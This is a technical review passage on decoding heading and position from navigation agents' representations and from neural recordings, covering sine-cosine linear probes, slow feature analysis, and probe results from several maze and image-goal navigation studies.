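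The predicted vector shrinks most when opposite headings look alike, as in a straight corridor with identical ends and identical walls, where the agent has no memory of which way it came in. Since cos(θ + 180°) = −cos θ and sin(θ + 180°) = −sin θ, the cosine and sine each average to zero over the two possible headings. The probe therefore predicts a vector close to zero, and its direction depends on tiny errors. The angular error is then close to chance, even though the agent's activity may precisely encode the axis it is facing along.

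Doubling the angle recovers that axis. The values of cos 2θ and sin 2θ are the same at θ and θ + 180 degrees, so a probe can predict them, and

axis = ½ atan2(ŝ₂, ĉ₂)

where ĉ₂ and ŝ₂ are the predictions for cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The error of an axis cannot exceed 90 degrees, and its chance level is 45. *IndoorBEV* (2026), a laser-based perception system for indoor robots, uses this encoding for the orientation of objects. On real-world data it reduced the median error from 40.0 to 24.6 degrees. The same reasoning extends to a square room with four identical walls, where the probe would have to predict cos 4θ and sin 4θ.

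A probe for the doubled angle can supplement the ordinary one but cannot replace it. If the activations are exactly cos θ and sin θ, they fully determine the agent's heading, yet the best linear prediction of cos 2θ from them is zero at every heading.

### A circle in the activity

If an agent has 256 memory units, their activity is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and the probe's two sets of weights project that point onto a plane. Sine-cosine decoding is exact if the projected point moves around a circle at the same rate as the agent turns, and nothing else moves it. The full activity can follow a much more complicated curve, and it can vary with position and speed, as long as none of this affects the projection. An ellipse also works, because different weights can turn it into a circle.

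Having a closed loop in the activity is not enough. Consider four units with activations cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ. They determine heading completely, because subtracting the doubled angle from the tripled one leaves θ. But cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated with all four units, so both regressions predict zero and the decoded heading is no better than chance. A decoder that can multiply units together would succeed, since

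cos θ = cos 3θ cos 2θ + sin 3θ sin 2θ

Head-direction cells carry heading in a form that suits a linear probe much better. Suppose N units have preferred directions φ_i spaced evenly around the circle, and each unit responds with the same symmetrical bell-shaped curve f(θ − φ_i). Such a curve is a sum of waves:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁ cos x + a₂ cos 2x + …

If the probe weights each unit by the cosine or the sine of its preferred direction, it gets

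Σ_i cos φ_i · f(θ − φ_i) = (N a₁ / 2) cos θ

Σ_i sin φ_i · f(θ − φ_i) = (N a₁ / 2) sin θ

The weights cancel the constant and all the other waves with fewer than N − 1 cycles per turn. The remaining waves are weak in a broad bell, so the projection is almost exactly a circle with a radius of N a₁ / 2, and the regression only has to rescale it. For example, the bell f(x) = exp(2 cos x − 2) falls to half its height 49 degrees from its peak. Eight units with this bell give an error below 0.01 degrees, while four give an error of up to about 7 degrees.

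*Linking Cellular Mechanisms to Behavior* (Hasselmo and Brandon, 2008) uses idealised head-direction cells in a model of how animals keep track of their position. Each model cell responds as a cosine of the direction of movement, multiplied by speed, so inverting a 2-by-2 matrix recovers the movement from just two cells. Real head-direction cells have narrower curves and cannot fire at negative rates, but Hasselmo and Brandon point out that summing over many cells with different preferred directions could produce the cosine, as the weighted sums above do.

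We can fit a probe without knowing the preferred directions, because least squares finds suitable weights from the recorded headings. It can often compensate if those directions are unevenly spaced.

### Reference directions that change between rooms

A network may encode heading accurately, but relative to a reference direction that differs from room to room. Suppose its two activations in room k are cos(θ − α_k) and sin(θ − α_k), where θ is the heading and α_k is the room's reference direction. A linear probe fitted in one room is exact there, because its weights can undo a fixed rotation. But a single probe for all rooms must apply the same rotation everywhere, so it cannot be exact in every room.

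When two rooms have reference directions 90 degrees apart and supply equal data, the best single probe uses the rotation halfway between them. Its predicted vector has a length of 0.71 and points 45 degrees too far left in one room and too far right in the other. If the reference directions are 180 degrees apart, the two rooms cancel and the probe predicts zero. With many rooms and random reference directions, the prediction is also close to zero, so heading seems absent from the network even though the network encodes it accurately within each room.

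Fitting a separate probe in each room reveals the problem, as does applying one room's probe in another. In the second test, the signed errors will all be close to the same angle. If the network had no information about heading, they would be scattered around the circle.

For an agent without a compass, the reference direction changes with every episode, so the probe should predict heading relative to the start. *StageVLN* (2026), a system that follows spoken-style route instructions, avoids a global reference direction in its training by learning to predict the sine and cosine of the angle between the agent's current and earlier headings. These values don't depend on which direction counts as zero.

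### Position on a circular track

The method works for any quantity that repeats, and neuroscientists use it for position on a track that an animal runs lap after lap. If the track has length L, position x corresponds to the angle 2πx/L. The end of one lap and the start of the next then have nearby angles, like 359 degrees and 1 degree. *An Uncertainty Principle for Neural Coding*, a modelling study of spatial coding in rodents, uses this method. It fits weights for the sine and cosine with a pseudoinverse, applies atan2 and converts the angle back to distance.

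*One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* (Wen, Sorscher and colleagues, 2024) applies the sine and cosine method to grid cells, neurons that fire at several regularly spaced locations. Mice ran along a 2-metre virtual track to find an unmarked reward. The firing pattern of a single group of grid cells repeats within the track, so the researchers pooled all the groups they had recorded at once and fitted linear regressions to cos(2πx/L) and sin(2πx/L), where x is the mouse's position and L is the track length. On this track, an angular error of 18 degrees corresponds to 10 centimetres.

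During the session, the researchers moved some of the landmarks by 35 centimetres, which distorted the grid cells' firing patterns. No fixed linear decoder could then locate the mouse correctly in all the layouts, even one fitted to data from all of them. The mice, however, recovered their earlier accuracy in fewer than ten trials. In a simulation, a readout that used the same cells and adjusted its weights whenever the mouse received a reward soon predicted the reward's location in each layout. The mouse's brain may therefore be able to recalibrate how it reads the grid cells, which a fixed probe cannot do.

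Wen and colleagues also found circles directly in the grid cells' activity. They estimated each cell's position within the repeating pattern, expressed it as three angles, and used the cosines and sines of those angles as weights. For each angle, the two weighted sums of activity traced a ring. A sine-cosine probe uses the same kind of projection but gets its weights from a regression on position, whereas these weights came from the cells' firing patterns in the dark.

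### Bins, degrees and probabilistic models

Another option is to divide the circle into bins and fit a classifier. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* used 16 bins to decode the direction of the goal relative to the agent's heading. Its decoder, a small nonlinear network, had an average error of about 60 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), the agent itself predicts the direction of the route, using 24 bins of 15 degrees. The agent also turns 15 degrees in one step, so each prediction corresponds to a whole number of turns. Averaging over three bins instead of taking the most likely one changed none of the agent's recorded actions.

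As with position, a classifier can represent ambiguity, for example by giving two opposite headings half the probability each. But its output is coarser, and it needs more parameters. Ordinary classification training also penalises probability placed on a neighbouring bin as much as probability placed on the opposite one.

The two kinds of linear probe can disagree completely. If the activations are cos θ and sin θ, a classifier can give the bin centred on φ_k the logit

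cos φ_k cos θ + sin φ_k sin θ = cos(θ − φ_k)

which is largest for the correct bin, so both methods succeed. In the four-unit network with only doubled and tripled angles, similar weights give the logit cos 2(θ − φ_k) + cos 3(θ − φ_k). This is also largest for the correct bin, although sine-cosine decoding is at chance. Choosing the largest of 24 numbers is a nonlinear step, and here it makes the difference. Success with bins alone therefore does not show that the activity contains a circular projection.

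Some researchers regress on the angle directly. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (2019) trained nonlinear networks to output an agent's orientation from the representation inside its navigation network. A nonlinear decoder can approximate the jump from 360 to 0 degrees with a steep drop, but its output can still be badly wrong for headings within that drop. Regression on degrees is reasonable when the agent's headings stay within a narrow range that excludes the jump.

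Probabilistic circular models keep the two weighted sums but fit them differently. *Spatial coding dysfunction and network instability in the aging medial entorhinal cortex* decoded position on a circular virtual track with a spherically projected linear model. This model treats each angle as the direction of a hidden two-dimensional vector with Gaussian noise, and the two weighted sums of neural activity give the vector's average. Only the direction is observed, so the weights are estimated with an iterative procedure called expectation maximisation. Least squares, by contrast, penalises a predicted vector that points the right way but has a length of 1.5 instead of 1.

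The ageing study scored its predictions with the average cosine of the error, which is 1 for perfect decoding and 0 for random guesses. A constant error of 20 degrees would score 0.94, and one of 60 degrees 0.50. *StageVLN* trains its relative-heading output with a related loss, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true vectors, which also ignores the vectors' lengths. Neither approach can use the simple formula that solves ridge regression in one step.

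### Twelve decoders on head-direction cells

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Neural Decoding Methods and Population Coding*, tested whether more complex decoders read heading more accurately. They used 27 recordings of three to nine head-direction cells each, from five regions of the rat brain. With every method, they decoded the cosine and sine of heading and converted the result back to an angle. They scored the methods by median angular error, which a few large mistakes hardly affect.

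Ten of the twelve methods performed similarly, with no statistically significant differences. They included several neural networks and the Wiener filter, which here is a linear regression on the cells' firing rates. An LSTM had the lowest average error, 34 degrees, but took an average of 6,338 seconds to train, while the Wiener filter took 0.29 seconds. With so few recordings, a small advantage for the networks could have gone undetected.

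The two weaker methods, vector reconstruction and the optimal linear estimator, also use weighted sums. Vector reconstruction estimates each cell's preferred direction and adds up arrows in those directions, each as long as the cell's firing rate. If all the preferred directions lie in one half of the circle, the sum can't point into the other half, because firing rates are never negative. The optimal linear estimator uses better arrows but has the same limitation. A regression with offsets can avoid it, because the offsets can point the prediction into the other half when the cells are silent.

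Decoding was more accurate with more cells and with more sharply tuned cells. It was most accurate in the anterior thalamus, even when the researchers used only three cells from each recording. An error of 34 degrees from a few noisy neurons is therefore a poor benchmark for an artificial agent, because a probe can use hundreds of the agent's units, recorded without noise.

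## Position and heading in features computed from a single image

An agent without memory chooses each action from the current image alone, so any information about position or heading in its representation must come from that image. In *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks*, Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues compared four ways of turning an image into features for such an agent. They examined what information about position and heading the features contain, and measured how well agents learned to navigate with them.

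### Four environments and four encoders

The researchers used Miniworld, a simple 3D simulator. The agent sees a colour image of 60 by 80 pixels and can turn 15 degrees left or right or take a small step forward. It gets a reward only when it reaches a red cube, the only object present.

In StarMazeArm, several arms lead off a central room, and the cube is always at the end of the same arm. StarMazeRandom has the same layout, but the cube's position changes randomly between episodes. WallGap has two rooms joined by a gap, with the agent starting in one and the cube in the other. The rooms have identical textures, and only a distant skyscraper, visible from some places, distinguishes them. In FourColoredRooms, each room has a different colour and each wall has a different brightness, and the agent and the cube both start in random places.

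Two of the encoders, hierarchical slow feature analysis and principal component analysis (PCA), learned from images before any reward was involved. PCA finds the weighted sums of pixels that vary the most. The researchers fitted both encoders to 80,000 images from an agent that moved at random through each layout with the cube removed. They kept 32 features from each method and then froze the encoder.

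The other two encoders were convolutional networks trained jointly with the policy, using reward. NatureCNN is a standard design with 512 outputs, and CustomCNN's layer structure is modeled on that of the slow-feature network. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained five agents for each combination of encoder and environment. None of the agents had memory.

### Slow feature analysis

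When an agent turns a few degrees, a single pixel can change from wall to floor, while the agent's heading changes only slightly and its position not at all. Slow feature analysis uses this difference. It looks for functions g_j of the image I(t) whose outputs y_j(t) = g_j(I(t)) change as slowly as possible, which means minimising

Δ(y_j) = ⟨ẏ_j²⟩

where ẏ_j is the rate of change and the angle brackets denote an average over time. Three constraints apply:

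⟨y_j⟩ = 0,  ⟨y_j²⟩ = 1,  ⟨y_i y_j⟩ = 0 for i < j

Without the first two, a constant output would win. The third forces each new feature to be uncorrelated with all the slower ones.

If the functions are linear, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Whiten the data, so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Subtract each data point from the next one in time.
3. Apply PCA to these differences and keep the directions in which they vary least.

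Linear functions of pixels are too limited for most purposes, so slow feature analysis usually starts by adding the squares and products of the inputs. For a whole Miniworld image, with 14,400 colour values, that would add about 104 million numbers. The hierarchical version avoids this by starting with overlapping patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Each layer reduces its input with linear slow feature analysis, adds squares and products, and extracts slow features from the result. The next layer combines neighbouring patches, and the last layer covers the whole image.

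Time matters only during training. Once the functions are fixed, they compute every feature from a single image, without averaging over past images.

### Why the slowest features are waves

*Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) derives mathematically what this method should find in the views of a simulated rat. It assumes that every combination of position and heading produces a different image. Any function of the image is then also a function of position and heading, so the derivation does not depend on the details of the images.

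Take a corridor of length L in which the animal visits every position x equally often, with a mean squared speed of v² everywhere. By the chain rule, a feature g(x) changes at a rate equal to its slope times the speed, so

Δ = v² ⟨g′(x)²⟩

Minimising this under the constraints gives a wave equation, g″ = −k²g, with a slope of zero at both ends of the corridor. Its solutions are

g_j(x) = √2 cos(jπx/L),  Δ_j = v² (jπ/L)²

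The slowest feature is half a cosine wave that falls from one end to the other. It is slower than the coordinate itself. When both are scaled to a variance of 1, the coordinate has a Δ of 12 v²/L², while the half wave has a Δ of π² v²/L², or about 9.9 v²/L².

Heading has no end walls, but a feature must have the same value at 0 and 360 degrees. The solutions are therefore √2 cos kθ and √2 sin kθ, with Δ = ω²k², where ω² is the mean squared turning speed. In a rectangular room, the features are products of waves in x, y and θ, and their Δ values add up:

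Δ = v²π² (l²/L_x² + m²/L_y²) + ω²k²

Here v² refers to the speed along each axis, and l, m and k are the numbers of half waves in x, half waves in y and full waves in heading.

The order of the features depends on how the animal moves. In a square room 10 metres wide, with a typical speed of 0.5 metres per second along each axis, heading gives the slowest feature only if the typical turning speed is below 9 degrees per second. At 25 degrees per second, seven position features come before the first heading feature. Franzius and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. The network's slowest features depended on position but not heading when their virtual rat turned quickly relative to its movement, and on heading but not position when it turned slowly. In Miniworld, the agent turns 15 degrees in a single step but needs many steps to cross a room, and Lange and colleagues found that heading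 mostly appeared in the later features.

Half a cosine wave is not a coordinate, but a linear probe can turn it into a good approximation of one. If f = cos(πx/L) and x is uniformly distributed, the covariance of x and f is −2L/π², the variance of f is 1/2 and the variance of x is L²/12. The best linear readout is

x̂ = L/2 − (4L/π²) cos(πx/L)

and its score is

R² = (2L/π²)² / (L²/12 × 1/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

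In a 10-metre corridor, the probe's typical error is 35 centimetres. The error is largest at the ends, where the probe places the agent 95 centimetres too close to the middle. Adding the second wave, cos(2πx/L), does not help because it has the same value at both ends and is uncorrelated with x. Adding the third, cos(3πx/L), raises R² to 0.998. Heading needs no such approximation because the slowest heading features are cos θ and sin θ, exactly what sine-cosine decoding needs.

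In practice, slow features seldom match single waves, because waves with nearly equal Δ values get mixed. An ordinary least-squares probe can undo this mixing. Franzius and colleagues added a final linear step, independent component analysis, that turned the waves into units resembling place cells or head-direction cells. This step makes the units look much more like a map, but if it keeps all the features, it does not change the accuracy of least squares.

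The theory allows any function, but a real network can compute only a restricted set. *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* (2018) trained a convolutional network by gradient descent to extract slow features from views only 90 degrees wide. Opposite views from the same spot do not overlap at that width, yet after independent component analysis the network's features encoded location regardless of the view.

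A policy can also use such features linearly. Böhmer (2012), in *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis*, extracted slow features from the camera images of a wheeled robot and computed the value of each action as a weighted sum of them. The robot reached an unmarked goal area in about 80% of test trials. The features were specific to the room where the robot collected its images.

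### What the four encoders revealed

To test the features, Lange and colleagues recorded 80,000 new steps of random movement in each environment. They fitted the sine and cosine regressions for heading on the first 40,000 steps and tested them on the other 40,000. They recovered heading from the 32 slow features to within a few degrees. PCA gave similar results. The predictions from NatureCNN were effectively noise.

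PCA features are weighted sums of pixels, so a linear regression on them is a linear function of the image. The PCA result therefore shows that heading was linearly decodable from the pixels, although the same method could not recover it from the features that reward training produced.

Before fitting the regressions in that comparison, the researchers reduced NatureCNN's 512 outputs to their 32 leading principal components, which may have discarded heading information in directions with less variance. A ridge regression on all 512 outputs would have been a fairer test. The researchers also did not probe an untrained copy of NatureCNN, so we cannot tell whether training removed the heading information or the architecture had already obscured it.

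To look for location information, the researchers coloured each point on a map of the environment by the value of a feature and inspected the maps, without fitting a regression. They did this for the first six slow features, the first six PCA features and the first six principal components of NatureCNN's outputs. The slow features produced clear patterns. For example, the first had a different, nearly constant value in each room of FourColoredRooms. Earlier slow features tended to distinguish large regions and later ones finer detail. PCA and NatureCNN also showed some location information, but in fewer features and with more noise. Inspecting features one at a time can miss a position code spread across many of them, which a linear probe would find.

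### Rooms that look the same

No decoder of single-image features can tell apart two places that look identical. In WallGap, the slow features had the same values in both rooms. In the star-shaped maze, they reliably distinguished the arms, even though the only visual difference between the arms was the angle at which the walls cut across the chequered floor.

Such a symmetry can greatly reduce the accuracy of position decoding. Suppose two square rooms of side L stand side by side and look identical, and the agent's exact place within its room can be determined from the image. The best guess along the line joining the rooms is halfway between the two candidate positions, so it is always off by L/2. The squared error is L²/4 and the variance of the coordinate is L²/3, so R² cannot exceed 0.25. The symmetry does not affect decoding of the other coordinate or heading.

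The result is worse if the two rooms match only when the floor plan is rotated by 180 degrees. Every image then fits two positions on opposite sides of the floor plan's midpoint, with opposite headings. The best guess for position is always the midpoint, so R² is zero for both coordinates. The predicted sine and cosine of heading are also zero.

In WallGap, the fourth slow feature still carried some information about heading. It was negative when the agent faced south-west and positive when it faced north-east. The skyscraper may have helped, since it breaks the symmetry wherever the agent can see it.

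Lange and colleagues consider such symmetries unlikely outside simple simulations, but buildings can come close to them. In *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, Son, Kim and Seo (2026) drove a robot through real corridors so repetitive that the available routes looked nearly identical. Their best system reached the goal in only 60% of trials.

### Decodable pose and shorter episodes

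If a clear code for pose (position and heading together) helps an agent navigate, agents with slow features should reach the cube sooner. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training (lower is better), with the range over five agents in brackets. For the last column, the researchers steered the agent themselves, with a view of the map, for ten trials per environment.

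| Environment | Slow features | PCA | NatureCNN | CustomCNN | Random actions | Human with a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarMazeArm | 69 (52–82) | 773 (621–1069) | 415 (270–592) | 652 (288–1487) | 1134 | 36 |
| StarMazeRandom | 147 (92–227) | 1005 (911–1099) | 309 (226–430) | 364 (194–443) | 1073 | 16 |
| WallGap | 277 (184–300) | 179 (168–191) | 266 (233–300) | 300 (299–300) | 300 | 76 |
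| FourColoredRooms | 232 (225–239) | 222 (212–233) | 187 (178–201) | 237 (211–250) | 231 | 53 |

Knowing position and heading should help most in StarMazeArm, where the cube never moves, so they determine the agent's way to it. The best agent with slow features turned towards the correct arm even when it could not see the cube. The best NatureCNN agent walked in circles until the cube came into view. CustomCNN did poorly although its layer structure is similar to that of the slow-feature network, so the structure alone does not explain the advantage of slow features.

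Differences in how easily heading can be decoded do not explain the agents' performance either. Heading was easy to decode from PCA features and apparently absent from the leading components of NatureCNN, yet the PCA agents took almost twice as long as the NatureCNN agents. Lange and colleagues take the poor performance of PCA and the convolutional networks as a sign that these encoders contain little or no information about location and heading, but their own heading regression contradicts this for PCA. Clearer location information may be what helped the agents with slow features, but the study had no location probe to confirm this.

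In FourColoredRooms, every wall looks different and the slow features varied clearly with location, but the agents that used them did no better than random. The best of these agents did not react to the cube when it appeared. The encoder had learned from images without a cube, and pose is of little use to an agent that cannot locate its goal. NatureCNN had learned from reward, and its best agent walked straight to the cube once it was visible. In StarMazeRandom, the best agent with slow features did respond to the cube, so the features must have retained some information about it.

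In WallGap, agents did better with PCA features. The best PCA agent wandered until it saw the gap, walked to it, then wandered again until it saw the cube. The best agent with slow features often set off in the wrong direction, as one might expect if its features confused the two rooms.

Slow features also had an advantage in these comparisons because their encoder had already been trained on 80,000 images from all over the maze. PCA was fitted to the same images but could compute only linear functions of them. The study did not include an agent that received its true coordinates and heading, a comparison that would have separated the value of pose from the other advantages of slow features.

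Singh's experiments with a world model give a clearer example of accurate decoding without reliable navigation. In a two-room arena, a ridge probe recovered position from one encoder's single-frame features with an R² of 0.997. A planner using the same model reached 94% of goals that lay 25 frames ahead in recorded episodes, but only 20% of goals 100 frames ahead. The encoder was identical in both tests, so a lack of position information cannot explain the failures at the longer distance. Many of the distant goals were also inherently hard, because they came from episodes in which the data-collecting agent had failed to reach its target.

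### Features organised around the goal

An agent's features may also depend on where it is trying to go. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, by Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues, examined an agent that Zhu and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to reach the viewpoint shown in a target image. The agent moved through realistic simulated rooms in half-metre steps and quarter turns. Its network compared the current view with the target image to produce a vector of 512 features, from which it computed the policy and the value.

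When the researchers projected these vectors onto a plane, the vectors grouped mainly by target. Within each group, they separated into strips by camera direction, and along each strip they varied gradually with location. In a simulated bathroom, the distance between two feature vectors correlated at only 0.09 with the distance between the corresponding locations. For pairs with the same target and camera direction, the correlation was 0.67.

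A low correlation of this kind does not rule out a linear position code. Suppose the features consist of the agent's coordinates in metres plus a separate code for the target, in which any two targets are 10 units apart. Two views one metre apart then differ by about 10 units if their targets differ, while two views three metres apart differ by 3 units if they share a target. Distances between feature vectors therefore correlate weakly with distances between locations, but a linear probe can ignore the target code and read the coordinates exactly.

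Muryy and colleagues mostly used nonlinear decoders, small networks with two or three layers, so their results do not establish that position was linearly decodable. They tested whether the midpoint between two feature vectors decodes to the midpoint between the two places. The estimates were scattered, and the error did not grow steadily with the distance between the places, as it did for a hand-built geometric model. This test makes sense only with a nonlinear decoder. For a linear one,

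W (z₁ + z₂)/2 + b = (p̂₁ + p̂₂)/2

so the decoded midpoint is always the midpoint of the two decoded positions, whatever the geometry of the features.

### Pose relative to a goal image

Recent studies of visual encoders have mostly looked for the goal's egocentric pose (its position and orientation relative to the agent) instead of the agent's pose in the room. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach the place shown in a goal image, in simulations of real buildings. They then froze each encoder and trained a nonlinear probe with about 3 million parameters to predict this egocentric pose from the current view and the goal image. They used a dataset of around 68 million image pairs for the probe and scored pose only on pairs whose views overlapped enough.

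Some encoders processed the two images separately. Others stacked them into a single input, which makes it easier to compare corresponding details. One stacked version also rearranged small patches of the images before processing them. Some agents first trained in a simulator that let them slide along walls, which makes navigation easier, and then continued training without sliding. The table shows results for agents tested without sliding.

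| Encoder and training | Goals reached | Poses correct within 2 m and 20° |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images | 12.8% | 26.8% |
| Stacked images | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Stacked and rearranged | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Stacked and rearranged, whole agent first trained with sliding | 65.7% | 41.4% |
| Stacked and rearranged, only the encoder first trained with sliding | 38.5% | 41.6% |
| Pretrained to predict relative pose | 81.7% | 96.8% |

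Leaving aside the pretrained encoder, navigation and pose accuracy are only loosely related, although Monaci and colleagues conclude that the two are clearly correlated. The pretrained encoder makes the correlation look clearer, but it had learned the probe's task, and the researchers exclude it from the comparison. The first two encoders had the same pose accuracy, but one agent reached more than three times as many goals as the other. The two agents whose encoders first trained with sliding also had nearly equal pose accuracy, but their success rates differed by 27 percentage points.

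A failed training run provides a rough low baseline for these scores. The researchers froze the memory and policy of a trained agent and trained a new encoder to work with them, but the agent never reached a goal. The probe still predicted 22.9% of poses correctly from that encoder's output. The 26.8% for separate images is only 3.9 percentage points higher.

Son and colleagues looked for a simpler quantity, the direction of the goal relative to the robot's heading, in encoders trained by imitation. They divided the 180 degrees in front of the robot into five classes, from far left to far right, and projected the encoder's features onto the axis that best put the class averages in order. After ordinary training, the five classes peaked in the correct order along this axis but overlapped heavily.

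Pretraining the encoder to spread five classes of goal direction along one axis raised the success rate on a route with several intersections from 48% to 74%. Pretraining it only to classify the five directions lowered the rate to 16%. Both kinds of pretraining taught the encoder about goal direction, so the benefit depended on how the features were arranged, and perhaps on how well that arrangement suited the rest of the training.

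## Position in the memory of agents trained on mazes and cities

Memory may let an agent distinguish places that look the same. Mirowski and colleagues trained agents with and without memory in the same mazes, then decoded position from both.

### Five mazes and a linear classifier

The mazes came from DeepMind Lab, a collection of simulated 3D environments. Small mazes had 5 by 10 cells and large ones 9 by 15, and each size had two versions. In one version the goal never moved, and in the other it moved to a random place at the start of each episode while the walls stayed the same. An agent that reached the goal respawned somewhere else and had to find its way back. The fifth maze, the I-maze, had a central corridor with two arms at each end. The goal was hidden in an alcove in one of the four arms and changed arms between episodes.

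The simplest agent was a feedforward network that computed 256 features from the current image and chose its action from them. A second agent added a 256-unit LSTM. The remaining agents had two stacked LSTMs. The first also received the previous reward, and the second also received the agent's velocity and previous action. Most of these agents also had auxiliary losses. Some predicted depth from the encoder or the upper LSTM, and some predicted loop closure, which is whether the agent has returned to a place it visited earlier.

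The position probe was a linear classifier that predicted which maze cell the agent was in. It took its input from the agent's LSTM (the upper one if there were two), or from the encoder's features in the feedforward agent. For each type of agent and maze, the researchers trained 64 agents with different settings and reported the probe's accuracy for the best one. The table gives that accuracy, then the same agent's average score over 100 test episodes.

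| Agent | Small maze, fixed goal | Small maze, changing goal | I-maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 64.3%, score 84 | 51.8%, score 64 | 42.2%, score 102 |
| One LSTM | 88.6%, score 110 | 51.1%, score 66 | 87.8%, score 203 |
| Two LSTMs, depth prediction from the upper one | 95.4%, score 122 | 85.5%, score 91 | 62.3%, score 269 |
| Two LSTMs, both depth predictions and loop closure | 94.5%, score 123 | 83.7%, score 75 | 61.0%, score 251 |

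### How uncertainty falls and rises

In a maze, the belief state of an ideal navigator is a probability b_t(x) for every cell x, with the update

b_{t+1}(x′) ∝ P(o_{t+1} | x′) Σ_x P(x′ | x, a_t) b_t(x)

The sum shifts the old probabilities according to the agent's movement. The factor in front then gives more weight to the cells where the new view is likely. Suppose all 50 cells of a small maze are equally likely at first, so the entropy is 5.64 bits. If the first view fits only five cells, the entropy falls to 2.32 bits. If the agent then walks forward and sees a view it could have reached from only one of those five, the entropy falls to zero. A respawn makes every cell possible again.

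The decoded probabilities in the maze agent changed much as this formula predicts, although a recurrent network need not compute it. Their entropy can rise after a respawn only if the agent's memory reflects the jump. The agents with two LSTMs could detect the jump from the reward for reaching the goal, which was one of their inputs. The agent with one LSTM received only images, so it had to detect the jump from the sudden change of view.

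Entropy could fall because the memory accumulates evidence, or because the agent walks from a blank wall to a distinctive junction and gets a more informative view. A second probe, fitted to the same agent's encoder, would separate the two explanations. If the memory accumulates evidence, its advantage over the encoder should grow with time since the respawn. Mirowski and colleagues probed the encoder only in the feedforward agent, a separately trained network.

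In *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) compared how accurately the goal's location could be decoded from an agent's memory and from other representations. Their agent, MERLIN, learns what to store in memory by predicting its observations and future reward. They tested it in randomly generated mazes on a 15-by-15 grid, so it could not have learned the goal's location during training. A small nonlinear decoder located the goal from MERLIN's memory with an average error of 1.67 grid units, and the error shrank with repeated visits. Decoding was less accurate from MERLIN's image encoder and from the LSTM of an agent trained only on reward.

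### What a single view reveals

In the small maze with a fixed goal, the probe identified the feedforward agent's cell 64.3% of the time, so a single view was often enough to locate the agent. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the encoder had memorised position in its weights. This is possible because the walls and the goal never moved, so training could have taught the network a response to each familiar view. The feedforward agents also navigated this maze competently, averaging 83% of a human expert's score.

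But if every junction has its own combination of wall colours and distances, the classifier can learn which combination belongs to which cell, even if the encoder has learned nothing about places. The 64.3% result therefore shows how recognisable the views were, but not how much the agent had memorised.

It is still a useful baseline for the other agents. The agent with one LSTM reached 88.6% in the same maze. Memory is a plausible source of the extra 24 percentage points, although the two agents' encoders also differed.

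### Accuracy and score

An LSTM alone did not improve position decoding. When the goal changed between episodes, the probe was right about 51% of the time for both the feedforward agent and the agent with one LSTM, and the two agents' scores were nearly equal. For the agent with two LSTMs and depth prediction, the probe was right 85.5% of the time, and the agent scored 91. This agent took an average of 14.0 seconds to first find the goal in an episode and 7.1 seconds to find it again, so it evidently remembered something about where the goal was.

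Mirowski and colleagues conclude that position accuracy and score seem to be correlated in mazes where localisation matters. In the small maze, however, the evidence for this comes mostly from the difference between two groups of agents. The two agents in the better group had almost the same accuracy but scored 91 and 75. The relationship is even less consistent in the large maze with a changing goal, where one agent had an accuracy of 51.0% and a score of 106, while another had 81.5% and 102.

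We also can't tell which feature of the better agents made their position easier to decode. Unlike the agent with one LSTM, they had two LSTMs, extra inputs and auxiliary losses. The velocity input alone could make a large difference, since path integration requires it. The researchers did not report position accuracy for an agent with two LSTMs and no auxiliary loss, which would have isolated the effect of the auxiliary losses.

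The researchers tested whether depth prediction merely speeds up learning. Because it roughly doubles the number of weight updates per frame, they gave a simpler agent, with one LSTM and no depth prediction, twice as many frames in the large maze with a changing goal. Between 120 million and 240 million frames, its position decoding accuracy rose from 33.4% to 64.1%, and the average score of the five best such agents rose from 57 to 90. The agent with two LSTMs and depth prediction reached 72.4% accuracy and an average score of 103 after 120 million frames. Because the simpler agent still lagged behind, the researchers believe that depth prediction does more than speed up learning.

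The study's tables lack an untrained-network baseline, and this comparison is the closest substitute. The agent with one LSTM had the same architecture and inputs at both stages, yet accuracy nearly doubled, so training probably accounts for much of the later figure. Some of the increase may instead come from a change in the probe's data, because agents move differently as they improve and so visit different places.

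Such differences in behaviour affect every accuracy in the table. An agent that reaches the goal more often also respawns more often, so it spends more time in the uncertain period afterwards. But an agent that takes direct routes visits fewer cells, which makes its position easier to classify. The study does not report a most-common-cell baseline for each agent. Each accuracy comes from a single agent, chosen for its high reward, so small differences between entries may be due to chance.

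### The I-maze

In the I-maze, the agent whose position was easiest to decode was not the best navigator. The agent with one LSTM had a decoding accuracy of 87.8% and scored 203. The agent with two LSTMs and depth prediction had a decoding accuracy of only 62.3% but scored 269. Once it had found the goal, it took 2.5 seconds on average to return to it, compared with 3.2 seconds for the agent with one LSTM.

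Mirowski and colleagues attribute this to the maze's symmetry. Rotating the I by 180 degrees leaves its shape unchanged, and opposite arms look nearly identical. From the central corridor, an agent reaches the top-left alcove by walking up the corridor and turning left twice, and the bottom-right alcove by walking down it and turning left twice. One routine therefore covers two arms, and its mirror image covers the other two. The agent can carry out either routine without distinguishing between the two arms that share it.

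The researchers looked for such routines by plotting the LSTM's activity with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. The activity of the agent with one LSTM formed a separate cluster for each of the four goal locations. The activity of an agent with two LSTMs, depth prediction and loop closure formed two main clusters, each combining diagonally opposite arms. Its position accuracy was 68.5% and its score was 252.

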